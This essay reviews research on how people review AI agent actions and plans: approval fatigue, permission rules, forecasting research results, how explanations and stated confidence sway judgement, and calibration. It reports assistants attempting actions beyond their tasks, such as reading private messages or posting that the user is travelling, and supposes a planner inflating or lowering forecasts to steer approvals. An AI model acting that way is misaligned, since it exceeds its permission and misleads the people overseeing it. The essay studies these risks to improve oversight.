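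In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If they approved harmless prompts as often as ordinary users do, their discrimination was only about 11 points, compared with 37 for the plain prompt in the approval study. The difference isn't surprising, since half of the requests in that study were unsafe and the volunteers only had to judge them.

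Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had an interest in this result because it was announcing that the check would become the default. The testers also had no personal stake in avoiding mistakes, because they weren't working on their own code. But this doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the beginning.

Careful people have this problem too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, as developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who hadn't. Unlike code, which can be read again before anyone uses it,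 a command takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code.

Many prompts give people little to review, which is part of the difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' review of actions played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Stating the consequences in the prompt would fix this particular fault.

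Consequence statements would also slow reviewers down. At the speeds in the approval study, someone who receives 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them with consequence statements and 27 minutes with plain prompts. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as the maze experiments suggest, they will soon stop reading the statements when nearly every request is harmless. Consequence statements are therefore probably useful only if they are rare, so the system would need another way to select which actions get one.

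People can make fewer decisions by reviewing the plan once and then letting the agent proceed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The itineraries for Japan showed that this assumption is risky. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on the responses of people who have stopped paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver, and may not reflect what people want.

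### Actions that nobody asked for

Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 that were necessary for its tasks and 7 that went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all 7 that overreached. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed the action, required the assistant to ask first, or forbade it.

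The table shows how often people approved an overreaching action when the assistant asked.

| Action | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
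| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who were asked about every action approved necessary actions more often than overreaching ones (94% versus 40%). Some approvals of overreaching actions may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome a call to the airport that they hadn't thought to request. It is harder to explain why a third of these people let the assistant read private messages that its tasks didn't require.

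The group with its own rules received fewer prompts, about 11 on average compared with 18, but approved a larger share of the overreaching actions. This is partly because people never saw prompts for actions they had banned. Even so, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan found that people had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, since some late recruits could only join the group with rules, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

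The prompts in this experiment described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount, so people knew that the assistant was about to read their bank transactions. To refuse, they also had to notice that none of the day's tasks called for it, which wasn't in the description. Hossain and colleagues displayed the user's original instructions word for word above the request. That reminder might help reviewers catch this kind of overreach more than a fuller account of the consequences would.

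## How well do reviewers judge proposals whose results come later?

The researchers who tested approval of agent actions could mark each decision right or wrong immediately because they had written the violations themselves. When a plan takes months to show its effects, somebody has to carry it out before anyone can tell which reviewers judged it correctly. People have done this with research proposals. Much like a plan with a consequence explanation, a proposal sets out what its author intends to do, why it should work and usually what results to expect. Experts who read only the proposals have been poor at predicting the results.

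### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed 43 research ideas from proposal to results. All were new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or getting facts right. Human experts wrote 19, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from the AI.

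Si and colleagues then assigned each idea at random to a researcher who had chosen its general topic. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and the code.

| Average score | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, after experiments | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, after experiments |
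|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

As written proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. After the experiments they scored lower on all four, though with so few ideas these final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also dropped more, and this difference is much less likely to be due to chance because it was statistically significant on every measure. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger drop, because reviewers gave both kinds of project nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

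Effectiveness is the score closest to a forecast. Reviewers reading a proposal had to guess whether its method would beat existing ones, and those scoring it later could look at the results. On the later form, a 6 meant noticeable improvements on some tests, a 5 meant mixed results, and a 3 meant no significant improvement. The average score for the human ideas barely changed, so reviewers were about right on average, but they had little idea which of those ideas would work. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was only 0.02 across the human ideas and 0.17 across the AI ideas. Some ability to forecast could have gone unnoticed, because in groups this small a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

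The written comments suggest why the scores changed. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the verdict was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The reviewers rarely examined the design of the experiments. Almost none mentioned missing comparisons with other methods or heavy computing requirements, which later reviewers noticed when they could read about the experiments.

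Reviewers could have spotted some faults before the projects began. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a quick search would have shown. Others included more work than anyone was likely to do. Reviewers liked an idea about adapting to different cultures partly because the plan included ratings from native speakers, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way, while no human ideas did. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result, so unrealistic promises account for only a small part of the fall in scores.

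### Predicting which of two ideas will do better

Review scores are partly a matter of taste, but Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a question with a definite answer in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published AI papers, left the results out of the descriptions, and asked which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Random guessing would be right half the time.

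Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs from their own areas of language research, with five experts on each pair. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The researchers also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and connected it to a program that finds and summarises earlier papers.

| Who predicted | Number of pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
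| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 without the training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs. Even the best experts' 60% doesn't show skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing their scores. If five people each judged nine pairs by flipping a coin, the best of them would average about 69%. Wen and colleagues call these 45 pairs challenging, so experts might do better on ordinary ones. They also found that mathematical complexity often misled experts into choosing the more complex method when it was worse.

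The trained system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, but its 77% accuracy on the full set is far above chance. The evidence from unpublished ideas is weaker. The system predicted whether each of 33 ideas, drawn from the same group that Si and colleagues had tested, would beat an existing method. It was right about 21 of them, which could be luck.

Models without the training scored near 50%, which would be chance level if they had judged each pair once. But each model saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted its answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so the models may have had some ability.

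The most accurate predictor in the study gives no reasons. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using only examples of its own reasoning that ended in the right answer. This version was about 48% accurate, compared with 77% for the version trained on outcomes alone. The researchers suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound and had reached the right answer by luck. A planner trained on explanations of its past successes could have the same problem, since a plan can succeed for reasons other than the ones given. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a small model that does give reasons for such predictions, which a reviewer can at least examine.

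The untrained GPT-4.1 judged proposals better when given summaries of the full texts of relevant papers, but worse when given only the abstracts. On 600 of the pairs, it scored 42.0% with no background papers, 38.8% with the abstracts, and 53.0% with the full-text summaries. The abstracts made it favour older ideas.

### Agreeing with experts about safety proposals

No benchmark can show which of two proposals is better when the research concerns, for example, the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore used experts' preferences as the standard. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 135 proposals for AI safety research, each 200 to 250 words long. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

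The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and the model has to pick the one that researcher preferred. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, did so 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

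Fable 5's lead over chance is doubtful. Its score of 60% on 92 pairs is barely outside the range expected from random guessing, and the best of 19 random guessers would come close to it quite often. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

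The 77% agreement between researchers covers only cases that somebody found clear, but an organisation has to decide on unclear ones too. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before any discussion or filtering. Agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident judgements after discussion, and to about 77% once the score gap was at least two points. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. A LessWrong forum commenter discussing *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. The models couldn't search the web.

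Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the recorded discussions by the cause of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, for instance how widely a technique would work. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A good consequence explanation could help with both kinds, about a third of the total. It would help less with the 21% where they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, or the 17% where somebody had misread the proposal. The misreadings are a little discouraging because the proposals were shorter than many consequence explanations would be.

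The preferences in TASTE are experts' opinions about proposals that nobody had carried out, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that a model can forecast results. In Wen and colleagues' study, each expert agreed with the majority on their pair 75.1% of the time, yet the majority was right less than half the time. (Five people flipping coins would agree with the majority 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards it.) A model that perfectly reproduced the first reviewers' scores in Si and colleagues' study would have rated the AI ideas above the human ones, but the experiments did not support that ranking.

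A low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model is bad at forecasting, either. If experts' preferences are a poor guide to results, a good forecaster will often disagree with them. Safety researchers also care about how important a result would be, so their preferences can be reasonable even when those preferences are poor predictors of results.

Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments one after another, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks are too different from those in TASTE to compare scores directly, but choosing the next experiment after seeing the last result seems easier than judging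 a whole proposal in advance. A reviewer may therefore learn more from a small trial than from a longer explanation.

### Proposals with and without their explanations

None of these studies compared judgements of the same proposals with and without the planner's explanation of what would happen. Si and colleagues' reviewers read full proposals, and Wen and colleagues' experts all read the same kind of description. The results show that people find proposals hard to judge, but they can't show whether explanations helped reviewers recognise good ideas or made weak ideas more attractive. Psychology experiments can test how causal stories affect judgement, but they rarely involve plans that somebody later carries out.

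Baig and colleagues came closest when they removed the question that each proposal was meant to answer. They had told the models to disregard how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' written justifications suggest that this factor drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals addressed the same question. On the 18 pairs of this kind, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher without the question. That is a difference of only about three pairs, and the question isn't an account of consequences, but the extra text may have made judgements worse. Si and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (2024), but funding decisions measure only whether a proposal was accepted.

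The missing experiment would start with proposals that researchers are about to carry out. Before any results exist, the planner would predict the results of each proposal, explain the prediction, and state a confidence level. The experimenters would randomly assign reviewers to see either the plan alone or the plan with this explanation. A third group could see the plan with an equal amount of extra detail about the method, in case longer proposals look more thorough. Reviewers would approve or reject each proposal, and once the results were in, the experimenters would compare how well each group had told good proposals from bad ones.

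Such an experiment would need roughly 1,600 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise in discrimination, assuming half the ideas work and reviewers approve about half of them. By comparison, Si and colleagues collected 181 reviews of finished projects, and Wen and colleagues collected 222 expert predictions. Reusing finished projects would avoid running new ones, but the planner would have to write its explanations without having seen the results, which is hard to guarantee once the papers are public.

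## How do stated causes and probabilities affect judgement?

A consequence explanation gives causes and probabilities for the effects it predicts. Psychologists have studied how people respond to both, mostly in experiments that didn't involve AI or plans. A causal story tends to make an outcome seem more likely, even when the story gives no evidence that it will happen. Stated probabilities could correct this, but people also respond to probabilities that carry no information.

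### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In 1977 Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later do a particular thing, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely to happen. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe this experiment and list later ones that found the same effect for elections, sports results and people's own scores on a word puzzle. In one of these, people who had explained a theory at the experimenters' request were still more confident in it a week later.

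*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed these studies and argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. In doing so, it argued, they look for supporting evidence and neglect the alternatives. If this is right, anything that makes people treat a possibility as true should have the same effect, even without an explanation. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), imagining Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election was enough to make students think his victory more likely. A reviewer who reads "if you approve this plan, by-products will fall" is also imagining that the plan works.

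Most of these participants wrote their own explanations, though, while a reviewer receives one from the planner. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments on received explanations. In one example from this line of research, the claim is that cows produce more milk when they listen to classical music, and the explanation is that the music relaxes them. Receiving an explanation made people more confident in the claim, partly because they came to see the explainer as more reliable. The effect was larger when the experimenters had presented the explainer as unreliable.

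Some of this increase is reasonable, because a person who can describe a mechanism is more likely to know the subject than one who can't. But a language model can write a plausible mechanism for nearly anything, so an AI planner's explanation is much weaker evidence that it knows the subject. Explanations also increase belief most when people have the least reason to believe the explainer, which is a little worrying. These experiments measured how strongly people believed a claim, not how well they told true claims from false ones. They can therefore explain a rise in acceptance, but they don't show whether reviewers get better or worse at telling good plans from bad ones.

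### Detailed scenarios

A causal story can make people judge an outcome more probable than logic allows. Two events together can't be more likely than either alone, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it with 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations.

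| Outcome | Who judged it | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (sharp rise in oil prices) |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses. The forecasters judged the more detailed diplomatic scenario more than three times as probable as the simpler one, even though the simpler one also covers every other way relations could break down.

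No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate after reading about it. If that explains the result, it would favour consequence explanations, since they would supply possibilities that reviewers had missed. But people also judge the more detailed statement more probable when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second option can't be more probable, yet 58% chose it. When the age condition applied to a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error.

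The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear if the question concerns frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general approach, but much less with the attempt to overturn the original findings. Asking for percentages doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students still gave the second a higher figure. A planner might do better to ask reviewers to picture a hundred cities making the same change and count the ones where it goes wrong.

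The effect is a problem for plans because a plan usually works only if every step succeeds. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Steps that must all succeed | Chance of success if each step is 90% likely | Chance each step needs for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
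| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |

A reviewer who reads that each of five steps is "very likely" to work may conclude that the whole plan is too. The steps of real plans are seldom independent. With a 90% chance of success for each step, the plan's chance could be as high as 90% if all five fail under the same conditions, but is only 50% if no two ever fail together. The planner should therefore state a probability for the whole plan as well as for each step.

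Tversky and Kahneman argue that thinking in scenarios favours outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as "the successful execution of a plan". But a careful plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, and no single story covers them all. The planner's account of success will be vivid, while the most accurate account of failure might be a dull list of unlikely events.

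Extra detail doesn't always lower a plan's chance of success, though, because some details describe precautions. A plan that can succeed by either of two independent five-step routes has an 83% chance of success, compared with 59% for a plan with only one. An effect can also occur for reasons the planner didn't give, so the chance that by-products fall is at least as high as the chance that they fall in the way the planner describes. For each detail, reviewers have to ask whether the plan depends on it being true.

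### The feeling of understanding

An explanation may also make reviewers think they understand a plan better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called a version of this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that the ratings fell after people tried to explain, and that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

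Explaining lowered confidence here but raised it in the work of Ross and colleagues, though the two kinds of study measured confidence in different things. Explaining why a patient might join the Peace Corps made people surer that it would happen, while explaining how a zip works made them less sure that they understood zips. A person could well have both reactions to the same plan, becoming more convinced that chloramine will reduce by-products while realising that they couldn't say how.

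*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when explanations come from a source people regard as an authority, such as an AI, because they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a conjecture, but it fits the first visual-puzzle study, where explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

One remedy is to have reviewers explain the plan in their own words before they approve it, but the evidence for this is mixed. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three experiments that after people tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, they also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a control group that explained nothing, because ratings can drop simply when people give them twice. So a reviewer who feels less sure after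 explaining a plan may just feel more ignorant in general, without having found the part they don't understand.

General humility could make a reviewer more careful or more deferential. Meyers and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who tried and failed to explain an economic issue then moved further towards the view of professional economists than towards the public's view. People who didn't have to explain anything showed no such difference. A reviewer who sees the planner as the expert might therefore trust it more after failing to explain something.

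### Finding the weakest step

Planners may still have reason to state causes. A causal account divides a prediction into parts, and a reviewer who can't judge the whole may be able to judge one of the parts. Suppose a plan depends on five independent steps, and the reviewer has time to check one. The planner gives four of the steps a 95% chance of success and the fifth a 60% chance, so the plan's overall chance is 49%.

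| What the reviewer checks | Plan's chance if the step holds | Plan's chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 49% |
| One of the 95% steps | 51% | 0% |
| The 60% step | 81% | 0% |

A reviewer given only a forecast of 49% would not know what to check. If the planner also gives the steps and their probabilities, the reviewer can find the most informative check, and one who knows the subject may notice that a step the planner rated at 95% should be rated much lower. This is a good reason for planners to state causes and probabilities together.

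The method can find faults only in the steps the planner lists, and the account of chloramine's intended effect had no faults. A reviewer who uses limited time to check the listed steps has less time to think about what the planner left out.

People also seem to judge an explanation's probability by its quality when they lack better evidence. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) found that people considered explanations with fewer causes both better and more likely to be true. They could overcome this preference when information about probabilities clearly favoured the more complex explanation. So a stated probability might keep reviewers from believing an explanation just because it is simple, if they take the probability into account.

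### "Sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"

People take notice of an AI's stated confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. They measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a random right answer had a higher estimate than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

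A model gives each possible answer a probability while choosing one, and these internal probabilities were a useful guide to how reliable its answers were, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so the explanations conveyed only a small part of the information about reliability that the probabilities contained. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by thinking the answers were more reliable than they were.

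In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed high, medium or low confidence in the answer. Each came in a long version, a short version, and a version with only the answer and the level of confidence. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, so they may have judged answers mostly by how thorough the explanations looked. A reviewer who knows the field might find the longer explanations more useful.

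The wording also mattered. People were much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in ones that began "I am not sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model really was. The models also gave reasons for whatever confidence the researchers had requested. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. Told to be unsure, the model correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity, but gave as a reason for doubt that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

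Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This simulates an honest AI, since no participant worked with one that always matched its wording to its confidence. The result suggests that people can use simple statements of confidence well when they are accurate, but cannot guard against being misled by inaccurate ones.

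Hedging can reduce overreliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. People who saw the AI express uncertainty relied less on its wrong answers and gave more accurate answers of their own, particularly when the AI hedged in the first person. The rise in accuracy matters because a general loss of trust would also have reduced overreliance.

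In an experiment summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was no longer involved, and feedback on people's answers weakened it without removing it. If reviewers absorb the planner's confidence in this way, an organisation can't treat the reviewers' confidence as a second opinion.

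### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A planner could also explain where its uncertainty comes from. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that picks out phrases where a claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then has a language model describe how they affect its own certainty. People rated and ranked the explanations, which can't establish whether anyone makes better decisions with them.

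Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect decisions in *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study that appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Each of 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another read explanations of its verdict, and a third got no real explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research.

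| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Discrimination | 39 points | 37 points | 37 points |
| Used when certainty was high | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used when certainty was low | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

Explaining the uncertainty seems to have made people slightly more cautious about both right and wrong verdicts than explaining the verdict did. But the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and all three were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none. Those given explanations also read less of the evidence, with 55% and 57% of the two groups opening every document, compared with 83% of the group without explanations. The explanations may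 therefore have saved some reading without measurably worsening people's judgement.

The certainty figures had a clearer effect. Across all groups, people used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. As in the experiments with "sure" and "not sure", the stated certainty was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty.

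The AI judged one claim, that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, to be false with 31% certainty. If this were the probability that the verdict was right, the AI should have judged the claim more likely true than false. The figure came from a measure of how evenly the model's output was spread over the possible answers, which doesn't have to match how often the model is right. The explanation of the uncertainty for this claim dealt mostly with matching phrases, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", and some participants found such explanations confusing.

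A reviewer of plans would find it more useful to know which fact about the world is missing than to see a list of phrases that lowered the planner's certainty. The reviewer could act on a statement like "Nobody has tested this water on the old pipes", but not on the list. The study fairly tests one method, but it doesn't show whether a better account of uncertainty would improve decisions.

### Scoring a planner's probabilities

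Whether a reviewer should act on a stated probability depends on the planner's record. A planner is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 90% of the effects to which it gives a 90% chance do happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

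Suppose a planner gives ten effects a 90% chance each, and seven of them occur. Each of the seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other three adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, so the score, which is the average over the ten effects, is 0.25. A planner that always says 50% also scores 0.25, whatever happens, so this planner's confident figures were no better than saying 50% each time. Saying 70% each time would have given a better score of 0.21.

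| Stated probabilities (70% of effects occur in every case) | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every effect | No | 0.25 |
| 50% for every effect | No | 0.25 |
| 70% for every effect | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% for half of them, of which 90% occur, and 50% for the rest, of which 50% occur | Yes | 0.17 |

The planner that assigns a 70% probability to every effect is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell from its predictions which effects to worry about. The planner in the last row gets a better score because its predictions provide that information.

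The overconfidence in the first row could lead a reviewer to approve plans that lose more than they gain on average. Suppose again that approving a bad plan loses five times what approving a good one gains. A reviewer who believes the planner's 90% will approve, expecting to gain an average of 0.4 units per plan. If the true figure is 70%, they will lose an average of 0.8 units per plan.

The Brier score also rewards planners for honesty. If a planner believes that an effect has probability *q* and states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A developer can therefore reward a planner for stating what it believes by training it on this score instead of on reviewers' approval, which rewards stating whatever gets plans approved.

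Ten predicted effects are too few to judge a planner by. Even if each really had a 90% chance of occurring and they were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that seven or fewer occurred. Effects of the same plan also tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred predictions about one plan may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. A planner that chooses which effects to predict can also improve its score by choosing easy ones, such as that the water will still flow next week. The organisation should therefore choose which effects are predicted, or compare planners only on the same ones.

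With enough outcomes, an organisation can also correct a planner's probabilities if the planner's errors are consistent. If consequences it rated 90% likely have occurred 70% of the time over several hundred plans, the organisation can show the reviewer 70% instead. This correction takes little effort, but it has to be redone for each new version of the planner and whenever the work changes.

### When to rely on the planner's figures

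The case for deferring to AI forecasts has become much stronger. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

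Few reviewers are as good at forecasting as these professionals. On questions like the ones in the contest, a reviewer who overrides such a system because its answer feels wrong will probably do worse. Similarly, when participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a much weaker model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time.

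A planner's figures deserve less deference than that. The contest's questions had public answers decided by others, and the forecasters gained nothing from one answer over another. A planner that wants its plan approved, or whose training rewarded approval, has a motive to state a high figure. Questions about one city's pipes may also depend on local facts that a reviewer knows and the planner doesn't.

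Even an honest planner will tend to overestimate its proposed plan's chance of success, because it picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose it considers 20 plans that each have a 70% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by five points. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 79% on average. The planner's estimates are right on average across all 20 plans, but the reviewer sees only the chosen plan, whose estimate is probably too high.

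An organisation can avoid much of this by getting the probability from a separate forecasting system that had no part in choosing the plan. It should track that system's accuracy on similar questions and use it to forecast specific outcomes by a set date, such as whether the worst tenth of sampled taps will exceed 15 ppb of lead within a year. Reviewers can then concentrate on facts the forecast may have missed. It seems reasonable for them to override the forecast when they can name a fact it probably doesn't take into account, but not just because they find the planner's explanation convincing.

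### Forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

A forecast of a plan's effects is conditional on somebody carrying out the plan. If the reviewer rejects the plan, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The contests don't have this problem, since most of their questions get an answer whatever anyone decides.

This can hide serious errors. Suppose a planner gives 50 plans a 90% chance of success and another 50 a 40% chance. The organisation carries out only the first group, and 45 of those plans succeed, so the planner's record looks perfect. But if 80% of the rejected plans would also have succeeded, the organisation has given up 40 good plans because of bad forecasts, and its records don't show this. A planner could use the same gap to get rid of options it disfavours, since a forecast low enough to get a plan rejected is never tested.

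A reviewer wants to know how much better things will be with a plan than without it. Even if the plan goes ahead, the reviewer can score only the prediction of what happens with it, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

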